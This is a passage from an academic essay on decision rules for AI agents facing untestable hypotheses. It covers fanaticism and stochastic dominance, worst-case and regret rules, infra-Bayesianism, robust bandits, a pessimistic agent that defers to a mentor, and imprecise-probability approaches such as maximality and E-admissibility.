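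Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. An agent with a utility cap of 100 breaks this rule. It prefers a 20% chance of 60 to a certain 10, because the gamble has an expected utility of 12. If every value is ten times as large, it prefers the certain 100 to a 20% chance of 600, because the cap reduces the 600 to 100.

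His other main argument relies on *stochastic dominance*. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Almost everyone, including people who reject expected utility, accepts that a dominating act is better. Neither *a* nor *b* dominates the other on its own, because *a* is more likely to yield at least 10 and *b* is more likely to yield at least 1,000.

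But an agent that cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about everything its choice will not affect, such as life in distant galaxies. In earlier work, Tarsney showed that this background uncertainty can make a long shot dominate. Suppose the agent has a credence of 2% in U, and its beliefs about the value of everything else follow a Cauchy distribution centered on zero with a scale of 1,000. (A Cauchy curve looks like a bell curve but gives much more probability to extreme values.) The chances of reaching various totals are then:

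| Total value of at least | With *a* | With *b* |
|---|---|---|
| −5,000 | 93.73% | 93.74% |
| 0 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 25.2% | 25.5% |

The same holds at every other level, so *b* dominates. The background is so spread out that the 10 units from *a* hardly change the chance of reaching any particular total. The 1,000 units from *b* change that chance so much more that even 2% of their effect is larger than the effect of *a*.

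Wilkinson uses this to argue against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose the agent's only uncertainty about the rest of the world is how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained, and that years of archaeology would reveal the answer. Someone who rejects fanaticism must accept that, for some small enough chance of winning, the safe act is at least as good as the long shot, however large the prize. If known background value makes no difference, this verdict will hold whatever the archaeologists find. But until they finish, the long shot can dominate, in which case the agent has to take it. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd to make a choice that you know you would reject after learning more, whatever you learned.

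Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not convinced by arguments for fanaticism, because the general principles behind them also create problems for fanaticism. One of these is *separability*, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on what happens in places they do not affect. Beckstead and Thomas use it to argue against timid theories, but Russell shows that it conflicts with stochastic dominance.

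Russell's example is a lottery *W* that creates 2 happy lives with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but create one life fewer, so *W* dominates both. By separability, having *W* both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having *X* here and *Y* there. Russell then links the lotteries with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates twice the result of *W*, minus one. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap roles. This doesn't change the probabilities for *X* or *Y*, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of *W*. Having *W* in both places is therefore supposed to be better than having *X* and *Y*, even though the total number of lives is always the same.

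Separability could still hold in a restricted form, and Russell finds that suitably restricted versions again support fanaticism. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His result weakens the case against caps and thresholds, because a fanatic who counts happy lives can't accept unrestricted separability either.

### Refusing to rank

Tarsney argues that people who dislike fanaticism should not adopt the opposite principle either. A thorough anti-fanatic always prefers a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however much the shift would gain or avoid. Tarsney proves that this leads in a circle. Imagine three equally likely states, and suppose for illustration that a probability of one in three counts as small. The numbers show how good the outcome is in each state:

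| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade improves every state by one and then takes four from a single state. The anti-fanatic accepts each trade because the large loss is improbable, and ends up worse off in every state. A smaller threshold only makes the sequence of trades longer. If the agent ignores probability differences below one in 10¹⁵, the sequence takes at least 10¹⁵ steps.

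Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid such circles, but only because they are sometimes fanatical themselves. If extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be close to the upper limit of utility, saving a life adds almost nothing to expected utility. An agent with bounded utility may then prefer a tiny further cut in the risk of extinction to saving a life.

Tarsney instead leaves some pairs of options unranked. An agent can then choose the safe act in most cases, treat each choice as a commitment, and refuse any later trade that would complete a cycle of trades. Stochastic dominance fits this approach because it ranks some options and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's estimate that, given how uncertain we are about the number of inhabited planets, stochastic dominance favors many long shots with probabilities down to about one in a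 billion, and probably lower. It may leave the agent free to refuse long shots with still smaller probabilities.

That would be a more principled limit than an arbitrary threshold, because it depends on the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the universe. But the result again depends on how much probability the agent gives to extreme values there, and it will never observe most of the universe. If the background followed a bell curve instead of a Cauchy curve, a sure gain would eventually do more than a long shot to avoid extremely low totals, so the long shot would no longer dominate.

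### When the strange hypothesis is probable

All of this assumes that the troublesome hypothesis is improbable. The Pascal's mugger hypothesis is improbable, but simulation hypotheses may not be. If the agent has the 20% credence in being simulated that Harris attributes to Bostrom, it will choose *a* only if utility is capped below 40, so nothing could be worth more than four times *a*'s modest gain. A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would have to be above 20%, and an agent that ignored every risk of 20% or less would not survive long.

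These bounds can even increase the influence of the simulation hypothesis. The agent that is 99% sure it is in a small, short simulation, where *b* is better by 1 unit, chooses *a* because a million units are at stake if it is not in a simulation. If it ignores hypotheses with a probability below 2%, it ignores the unsimulated world and chooses *b*. A leverage penalty has a similar effect. If the million units go to a million people, the penalty divides the probability of the unsimulated world by a million, but reduces the probability of a small simulation with few people much less.

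Yudkowsky thinks the leverage penalty has little to do with simulations, at least when the stakes are no larger than the visible universe, because the experience of living on Earth is strong evidence that one can affect the future. But a perfect simulation would produce the same experience, so this evidence can't favor the unsimulated world over the simulated one.

Excluding the simulation hypothesis makes the agent act as if the world is not simulated, whatever credence it would otherwise have given the hypothesis. A designer who thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated could build such an agent, but the agent would be certain that we are not.

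## Choosing by the worst case over a set of priors

Giving U one exact probability, or deleting it, commits the designer to a number that no evidence supports. In robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger did much to develop, the designer instead uses a range of priors and checks how much the conclusion varies across it. If every prior in the range favors the same act, the designer need not choose among them. Otherwise, the agent needs a rule for choosing an act based on the whole set.

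Under the *worst-case rule*, also called Gamma-maximin, the agent chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over the set of priors is highest. Under the *regret rule*, the agent calculates how far each act's expected utility falls short of the best act's under each prior, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### Two rules, two answers

Suppose the designer can narrow the probability of U to somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, but no further. As before, *a* yields 10 under T and nothing under U, and *b* yields nothing under T and 1,000 under U. The extremes lie at the ends of the range:

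| | U at 0.5% | U at 2% | Lowest expected utility | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act *a* | 9.95 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Act *b* | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4.95 |

The worst-case rule picks *a*, because 9.8 is more than 5. The regret rule picks *b*, because 4.95 is less than 10.2.

Both answers depend on where the designer put the ends of the range. With only two acts, the regret rule gives the same answer as a single prior at the midpoint. Here the midpoint is 1.25%, above the break-even credence of 0.99%, so the rule picks *b*. If the range ran from 0.1% to 1.5%, the midpoint would be 0.8% and the rule would pick *a*. The worst-case rule evaluates *a* at the top of the range and *b* at the bottom. With the top at 2%, it would switch to *b* only if the designer raised the bottom to 0.98%.

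The regret rule's choice also depends on which acts are available. Suppose we add an act *c* that yields 21 under T and loses 1,000 under U. At 0.5% it is worth 15.9, more than *a* or *b*, so *b* now falls short by up to 10.9. The largest shortfall is still 10.2 for *a*, and it is 19.4 for *c*. Adding an act that the rule rejects has therefore switched its choice from *b* to *a*, which can't happen under the worst-case rule.

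### A loss that no act prevents

The worst-case rule has a different weakness. Suppose that if U is true, the agent loses 1,000 whatever it does:

| | T is true | U is true |
|---|---|---|
| Act *a* | 10 | −1,000 |
| Act *b* | 0 | 0 |

Act *a* is still better by 10 under T, and *b* is still better by 1,000 under U, so an agent with a single prior chooses as it did before, and the largest shortfalls are still 10.2 and 4.95. But the lowest expected utility of *a* is now 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, and that of *b* is 0, so the worst-case rule switches from *a* to *b*. Any unavoidable loss above 320 makes it switch.

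This is defensible, because act *b* now works like insurance. It helps in exactly the case where things go badly, and a cautious agent might value that. But while expected utility and regret require only the stakes under each hypothesis, the worst-case rule also requires the agent to know how good a world with simulators is overall compared with a world without them, including everything the agent can neither change nor observe. Two designers who agree on the probabilities and the stakes can still build agents that act differently, just because one of them assigned "do nothing" a utility of zero under every hypothesis.

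Central banks face the same difficulty. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* measures the loss from a path of interest rates by how far inflation and output end up from their targets. Part of that loss comes from future shocks and from where the economy was already heading, and no interest rate changes it. The worst case for loss therefore tends to be a model in which the economy does badly under every policy. Regret subtracts the loss of the best policy in each model, so the unavoidable part drops out. Whether the bank is assumed to set its announcement before or after seeing the current shocks can also change which policy minimizes worst-case loss, but it doesn't change which policy minimizes worst-case regret. The paper therefore proposes minimizing worst-case regret.

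They compare each policy with what someone who knew the true model would do, rather than with the best act under each prior. For T and U, the largest expected shortfall is 2% of 1,000, or 20, for *a* and 99.5% of 10, or 9.95, for *b*, so *b* is again the better choice. But the two versions of regret can lead to different choices. With a range from 0.1% to 1.5%, *b* is still better under this version, while *a* is better under the version in the table.

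### What the axioms support

The best-known argument for the worst-case rule is a theorem that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. It starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act may give a lottery in each state of the world. In words, the axioms are:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- Its ranking does not jump when the probabilities in a mixture of acts change very slightly.
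- If one act gives a result at least as good as another's in every state, the agent likes it at least as much.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it still does after someone replaces the same fraction of both with the same sure outcome. This is *certainty independence*.
- If two acts are equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them is at least as good as either. This is *uncertainty aversion*.
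- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Any agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and a set of priors and applied the worst-case rule.

An urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions illustrates uncertainty aversion. A bet on either color might have no chance of winning, but if a fair coin picks the color, the chance is 50% whatever the urn contains. The agent choosing between *a* and *b* can hedge in the same way. If it does *b* with a probability of 10/1,010 and otherwise does *a*, its expected utility is 9.90 under every prior, slightly more than the 9.8 that *a* guarantees.

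Ordinary expected utility theory goes beyond certainty independence and requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, including one whose result varies from state to state. If the unavoidable loss were 1,000 under both T and U, both guarantees would fall by 1,000 and the agent's choice would stay the same. A loss under U alone is not a sure outcome, so certainty independence allows it to change the choice, and anyone who adopts the worst-case rule because of these axioms has to accept that.

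The theorem also derives an agent's set of priors from its preferences, if those preferences are suitable. A designer who is still deciding what the agent should prefer therefore can't use it to find out whether the range should end at 2% or at 5%.

### Contaminating a prior

A common way to build the set is *epsilon-contamination*. The designer chooses a base prior *p*₀ and a small number *ε*, and includes every prior of the form

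(1 − *ε*)*p*₀ + *εq*

where *q* can be any probability distribution at all. The tram analyst who gave 90% weight to her own view of the nonrespondents and allowed any view for the rest had a set of this kind, with *ε* at 10%.

An act's expected utility under such a mixture is (1 − *ε*) times its expected utility under *p*₀ plus *ε* times its expected utility under *q*. To make this as low as possible, put all of *q* on whichever hypothesis is worst for the act. So

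lowest expected utility = (1 − *ε*) × expected utility under *p*₀ + *ε* × utility under the worst hypothesis

Suppose the base prior gives U a probability of 0.5%, and *ε* is 1%. The worst result for either act is 0, so the lowest expected utility is 9.85 for *a* and 4.95 for *b*. Now someone thinks of a hypothesis V, under which *a* loses a million and *b* loses nothing. The lowest expected utility of *a* drops to about −9,990, and the agent switches to *b*. It would switch for any *ε* above about five in a million.

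V can matter even if the base prior *p*₀ gives it no probability, because its effect depends on *ε* times the size of the loss. However small *ε* is, a large enough loss overrides everything in *p*₀. If the possible losses from *a* have no limit and those from *b* do, *a* ranks below *b* for every *ε* above zero. If neither has a limit, both acts score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. Pascal's mugger needed his victim to give his story some credence, but here the designer has already supplied it by setting *ε* above zero. Contamination is therefore usable only with a lower bound on utility or a restricted list of hypotheses.

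Evidence can make this worse. Suppose a coin is fair under the base prior, and the agent sees ten tosses. One possible contaminant is a hypothesis that assigns that exact sequence a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin, and predicts disaster on the eleventh toss. If this hypothesis started with the full 1% of contamination, its posterior probability is 91%. After twenty tosses, the corresponding hypothesis has a posterior of 99.99%. An agent that updates every prior in the set and then looks at the worst one will soon be unable to rule anything out. The tram analyst avoided this because she contaminated only her conditional prior, where all the candidates assigned the survey results the same probability.

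A designer can also let the data determine the set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) includes every distribution that explains the training examples near a given input almost as well as the best-fitting one. The set gets smaller as the number of nearby examples grows. If only one distribution remains and the agent cares only about its average loss, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. If the set includes every distribution, the rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax, which ignores probabilities. In tests on classification and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions and only slightly reduced average performance.

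This works because more examples narrow the set of priors. But T and U fit every example equally well, so a criterion based on fit has to allow every probability of U from 0 to 1. The worst case is then 0 for both *a* and *b*, and the worst-case rule can't choose between them.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes the pointer from the comparison of program lengths, builds on it.) In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits, which could follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute.

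An ordinary Bayesian has to spread probability over what the odd bits might do. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead the whole set of distributions on which the even bits are 0. The agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses, and values a policy at

Σ (prior of the hypothesis) × (lowest expected utility of the policy within the hypothesis)

Such a worst-case average is called a *lower expectation*. The agent averages over its hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves unspecified.

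A designer can therefore include T and U as separate hypotheses with prior weights, in which case the agent averages over them and makes the same prior-dominated decision as before. The designer can also treat them as two possibilities inside one hypothesis. The agent then judges each action by the worse of the two, and its choice depends on how bad U is overall. The theory permits both approaches, and also a single hypothesis in which the probability of U lies between 0.5% and 2%.

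### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Lim showed that a worst-case agent can expect to regret learning something, because it imagines a different prior after each possible result. This can overturn a plan. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and the agent can take one of two bets on a ball drawn from it. The red bet pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow, which has a probability of at least 1/3. The black bet pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. The agent therefore plans to take the black bet.

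Suppose the agent learns before betting that the ball is not yellow, and updates every prior in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected payoff is now 1/3 for the red bet and 0 for the black bet, so the agent switches to red. It does so even though it knew when it made its plan that both bets would pay the same on yellow.

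Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the switch by attaching two numbers to each distribution, a scale and an offset. The value of a policy is then

scale × expected utility + offset

When an observation rules something out, the agent removes that branch without scaling up the others, and adds what the branch would have been worth to the offset. If the probability of yellow was *y*, what remains is 1/3 for red, 2/3 − *y* for black, and an offset of *y*. The red bet is worth 1/3 + *y*, which could be as low as 1/3. The black bet is worth (2/3 − *y*) + *y*, which is 2/3 whatever *y* is. The agent keeps to its plan. (It then rescales everything, which changes nothing in this case.)

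The drawback is that the agent can't update its beliefs without using its utilities. If yellow paid nothing on either bet, the offset would be 0 and the agent would choose red. Kosoy confirms that the update depends on the utility function and on what the agent would have done in the branches that did not occur. An agent with a single prior needs no offset, because *y* would be a fixed number added to both bets.

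The same method handles predictors, as in Newcomb's problem. The agent assumes that the predictor may predict anything, but that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility. Infinite utility is never the worst case, so the agent plans for a correct prediction and takes only one box. As Kosoy notes, this assumption is consistent with everything the agent sees, because a good predictor's forecasts never fail. The agent therefore gets the recommended answer from an assumption that it can't test and that its designer chose for its effect on the decision. A later version replaces the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which marks a false prediction as impossible.

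Choosing by the worst case fails in some variants of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the second box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both never sees a full box, so the prediction is never tested. Kosoy suggests that the agent could sometimes act at random, which gives every situation some chance of arising, but finds this "a little hacky".

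### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the agent makes the same choice repeatedly. In their main test, the agent chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with 70% probability, and the other gives the same reward with 30% probability. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which lever is better, but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky.

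The researchers compared it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the act with the highest expected reward. The table gives each agent's median regret, meaning how much less it could expect than someone who knew the world:

| | Bayesian | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of worlds risky, and the Bayesian's prior is right | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% of worlds risky, but the Bayesian's prior is 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
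| 1% of worlds risky, and the Bayesian's prior is right | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the second row, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent's prior was wrong by a factor of 99, though, and a Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The result therefore supports worst-case reasoning for a designer who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 99%. In the mostly safe worlds, such caution greatly reduces reward. The worse lever yields 0.4 less per pull, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of it. The agent also avoids the better lever and so leaves the danger untested, as the agent with a dogmatic prior did.

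In a second test, the first lever's chance of paying could be anything from 30% to 70% in each round, and the second's anything from 40% to 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees at least a 40% chance. It would not switch even if the first kept paying more, and Aryal and colleagues think this is correct, because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive. They compared the agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of chances, but acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have pulled the second lever.

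### Learning which guarantee holds

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. Other work shows that an agent can do better by learning which set of distributions it faces. This work studies a *bandit problem*, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees an outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version, now called *robust bandits*, in which each arm has a fixed set of distributions that the agent doesn't know at the start. In every round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set.

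*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe quite well what happens when the robot pushes a cup, but it can at best narrow the behavior of the people around it to a set of probability distributions, and those people may also react to what it did last week.

"Regret" has a different meaning here than in the regret rule. It is the agent's shortfall from the reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the sets from the beginning. Comparing it with the best policy in hindsight would be too demanding, because in some problems that shortfall has to grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds for two cases:

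- When a linear formula describes the sets, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Kosoy had already shown this, but the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the class of hypotheses, where the old one grew with its square.
- When the agent moves between *S* states by means of *A* actions, in *T* episodes of *H* steps each, regret is at most about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound grows tenfold and the old one about 22-fold.

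In both cases the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The agent also benefits if its world is better than the worst case. Suppose that an arm's average reward is at least 0.3 under one hypothesis and at least 0.6 under another, and both hypotheses are true. The agent's average reward will approach or exceed 0.6, because the guarantee holds for every true hypothesis. How much reward the agent loses through pessimism therefore depends on whether one of its hypotheses describes the favorable features of its world.

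Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithm fast. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a linear case that can be solved in polynomial time with regret of about √*T* over *T* rounds, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

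A simpler version of their learner combines optimism and pessimism. It plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps a region of averages that it considers possible, and enlarges the region when a block's average falls outside it. If the region contains no possible average for some arm, the learner plays that arm for the next block. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst possible average is best. Because the region starts small, these worst cases are too optimistic at first, so the learner tries arms it would otherwise avoid. Its regret grows as *T* to the power 2/3.

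Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner may never discover all the constraints on the adversary, since the adversary may use only some of its options. They say this does no harm because the learner doesn't need to know about options the adversary never uses. That is true in robust bandits because the agent can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. T and U predict the same observations, so in this setting they would also have to give the same rewards, and the choice between *a* and *b* could not arise. The bounds therefore don't cover an agent whose utility depends on something it can't observe, such as whether its world is a simulation.

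### Missing probability as ignorance

Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible continuations add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as ignorance. They consider the set of all priors that can be made by distributing it over those continuations. They then calculate utility with the Choquet integral, which generalizes expected value to such probabilities. Here it equals the lowest expected utility over the set.

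They prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, this lowest value equals the value that AIXI maximizes. In the worst continuation, every later reward is 0, which is also what the agent would get if the missing probability were a chance of death. AIXI as Hutter defined it therefore already applies the worst-case rule to missing probability.

The two readings can favor different actions when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the output stops before the agent receives anything. The agent weights successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking the first action is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking the second is worth 2/3, so the first is better. If stopping means ignorance, the worst possible continuation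 gives 1 at every step, since 1 is the lowest possible reward, and always taking the second action is worth 4/3. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even though this environment never gives it, lowers that value to 2/3 and makes the first action better again.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism. One could instead scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophical justification for this.

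### A pessimist with a mentor

Under the dogmatic prior, the threat of permanent zero reward kept an agent on a bad policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the same kind of threat to keep an agent from causing disasters that its designers never thought of.

Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds *β*, say 95%. It then follows the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human. At each step it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its posterior. If the mentor's value in that world would be much higher than the agent's worst-case value, the agent may let the mentor act. It always defers to the mentor if its worst-case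 value is zero.

Like Cohen and colleagues' Mentee, the agent ends up doing at least as well as its mentor while almost never asking for help. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses by a fair coin toss between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent learns to favor the first.

The safety result concerns any event *E* that a program of limited complexity could recognize. Let *w* be the prior of the true model. Another model agrees with the true one until *E* happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Let *c* be the ratio of its prior to that of the true model. As with the dogmatic prior, this ratio can't change until *E* happens. If *β* is high enough to keep the threatening model in the set, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself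 ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

(1 − *β*) / (*cw*)

The designers need a very high *β*, though they don't have to know what *E* is. If the true model has a prior of 1% and the threatening one has a thousandth of that, keeping the risk below 10% requires a *β* of 99.9999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model.

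Like the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, this one avoids new events whether they are good or bad, so it relies on the mentor to be the first to do anything new and worthwhile. The method also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no hypothesis can predict anything worse than the loss of all future reward.

The choice of *β* also determines which untestable hypotheses count. Suppose an agent gives T 98% and U 2%, in the version where *a* loses 1,000 under U and *b* always yields 0. If *β* is 95%, the agent's set contains only T, so it does *a*. If *β* is 99%, the set also contains U, so it does *b*. Once U is in the set, its probability no longer affects the choice. The agent switches from *a* to *b* at a *β* of 98%, and if T and U are the only hypotheses, no data will change that threshold.

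## Acting only where every prior in the set agrees

The worst-case and regret rules pick an act even when the priors in the set disagree about which act is better. An agent could instead leave the disagreement unresolved. Under the *unanimity rule*, also called maximality, it rejects an act only if some alternative has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. It may choose any act it has not rejected.

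Suppose again that the probability of U is between 0.5% and 2%. Act *a* is better at the bottom of the range and *b* at the top, so the agent may do either. If the designer had grounds for lowering the top of the range to 0.9%, *a* would be better under every prior and the agent would have to do it. If there are only two acts and the set contains exactly the reasonable priors, the rule permits both acts exactly when the choice between them is prior-dominated.

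*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the statistician Peter Walley's version of the rule. The agent prefers one act to another if the lowest expected value of the difference between them is above zero. The unavoidable loss that made the worst-case rule switch from *a* to *b* cancels out of that difference, so it has no effect.

### A compromise that is never best

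The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, *E-admissibility*, which permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. With two acts, the tests agree. They can disagree once there is a third act, such as *c* here:

| | T is true | U is true | Expected utility, U at 0.5% | Expected utility, U at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act *a* | 10 | 0 | 9.95 | 9.8 |
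| Act *b* | 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 |
| Act *c* | 6 | 300 | 7.47 | 11.88 |

Act *a* beats *c* when the probability of U is below 1.32%, and *b* beats *c* when it is above 0.85%. At least one of them therefore beats *c* at every point in the range, so E-admissibility rules *c* out. But neither *a* nor *b* beats *c* across the whole range, so the unanimity rule permits *c*.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) sees it as a drawback that the unanimity rule permits acts no prior recommends. He still finds the rule at least as plausible as its rivals, partly because E-admissibility can't be reduced to comparisons between two acts. E-admissibility permits *c* when the only alternative is *a*, and also when the only alternative is *b*, but not when all three are available. If the agent can randomize, both rules forbid *c*, because doing *b* with a probability of 30% and *a* otherwise has an expected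 value of 7 under T and 300 under U, which is better than *c* under every prior in the range.

### Keeping the status quo

Failing to rank two acts is different from finding them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to tell the two apart by making one act slightly better. Let *a*⁺ be a version of *a* that yields 11 under T instead of 10. An agent that was indifferent between *a* and *b* would now choose *a*⁺ over *b*. For an agent whose credences range from 0.5% to 2%, the break-even credence only moves from 0.99% to 1.09%, which is still within that range, so the agent still can't rank *a*⁺ against *b*.

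Evidence can also shift every prior in the set without bringing them into agreement. Suppose someone's priors give a probability of 45% to 65% that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. She then hears that an open letter calling for a pause has gained another 6,000 signatures. Every prior in her set moves up a little, but some are still below 50% and others above it.

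Because of this insensitivity, an agent might swap *a*⁺ for *b* and later swap *b* for *a*. The unanimity rule permits each swap, but *a* is worse than *a*⁺ under every prior.

*Knightian Decision Theory*, written by the economist Truman Bewley in 1986, added an assumption that prevents this. The agent treats one option as the status quo and leaves it only for an alternative that is better under every prior. If the agent has *a*⁺, it does not swap it for *b* and so never reaches *a*.

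The agent's choice then depends on where it began. If two agents have the same priors and utilities, but one started on *a* and the other on *b*, each will continue with the act it started on. People often have reason to keep the status quo, since change takes effort and others have made plans around the way things are. But those are ordinary reasons, and they belong in the utilities. A newly built agent has no status quo until its designer picks one, and doing nothing is just another act.

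The designer's choice of default can determine what the agent does. An agent that keeps its money by default will not pay Pascal's mugger if some prior in its set makes his claim unlikely enough, but an agent that has inherited a standing order to pay him every month will keep paying if some other prior makes his claim likely enough. The agent at the two levers would keep pulling the left one if its set contained both the dogmatic prior and the ordinary one. The rule seems reasonable when people can defend the default without relying on the disputed priors, for instance because they can easily reverse it later.

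Bewley grants that his theory often can't predict what someone will choose, and that this may be a defect. But he suspects that the indeterminacy is real.

### How one prior can veto a ranking

Adding a prior to the set can only remove rankings. Suppose a hundred priors all make *a* better than some other act by 10. The designer then adds one more, which gives a probability of one in 50,000 to a hypothesis under which *a* is worse by a million. Under that prior, *a* is worse by about 10, so the agent can no longer rank the two acts. If the designer keeps adding hypotheses with large payoffs in both directions, the agent will soon be able to rank almost nothing.

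Mogensen argues that ordinary charitable giving is already in this position. His example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. By the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates, spending that much on nets does as much good as preventing two to ten young children's deaths.

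However, saving children also affects the future. It may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population could damage the environment or speed up invention. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that cutting that risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives. So if the risk of extinction under some prior in the set is higher with the nets than with the wish by more than one in a quadrillion, the wish is the better gift under that prior.

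Mogensen thinks our evidence about the distant future is so poor that a rational agent's set would include such a prior. If so, someone who follows the unanimity rule and wants only to do the most good has no reason to prefer the nets. Mogensen expects the same to hold for many other comparisons, including those involving projects meant to reduce extinction risk.

He can't prove that the set must be this wide, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. He believes the usual ranking of the charities is probably right, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating our uncertainty.

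E-admissibility might preserve part of the ranking. Suppose a prior counts against the nets because it makes population growth likely and harmful. Under that prior, funding family planning should do even more good than granting a wish. If every prior that counts against the nets favors some targeted remedy in this way, granting a wish is never the best option, just as *c* never was, and E-admissibility rules it out. Mogensen doubts that such remedies exist, because many programs that looked sensible have turned out to do nothing or cause harm. Even if they exist, this would not put the nets above the remedies.

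### Whether to settle on a best guess

Some philosophers take such results as a reason to reject sets of priors. They think an agent that has to act should reduce the set to a best guess and maximize expected utility with that.

A person who answers "1.2%" when someone insists on a figure can consistently think that the evidence supports no figure that exact. The answer may only show what the person does under pressure. This is an objection to one argument for precise probabilities, which is that anyone can name a number if forced to, so the number must be what they really believe.

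Averaging the priors in the set doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent still has to choose weights. Even with equal weights, the average depends on the scale used for probability. If the priors give U probabilities from 0.4% to 2%, the midpoint on an ordinary scale is 1.2%, which favors *b*. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same factor, the midpoint is about 0.89%, which favors *a*.

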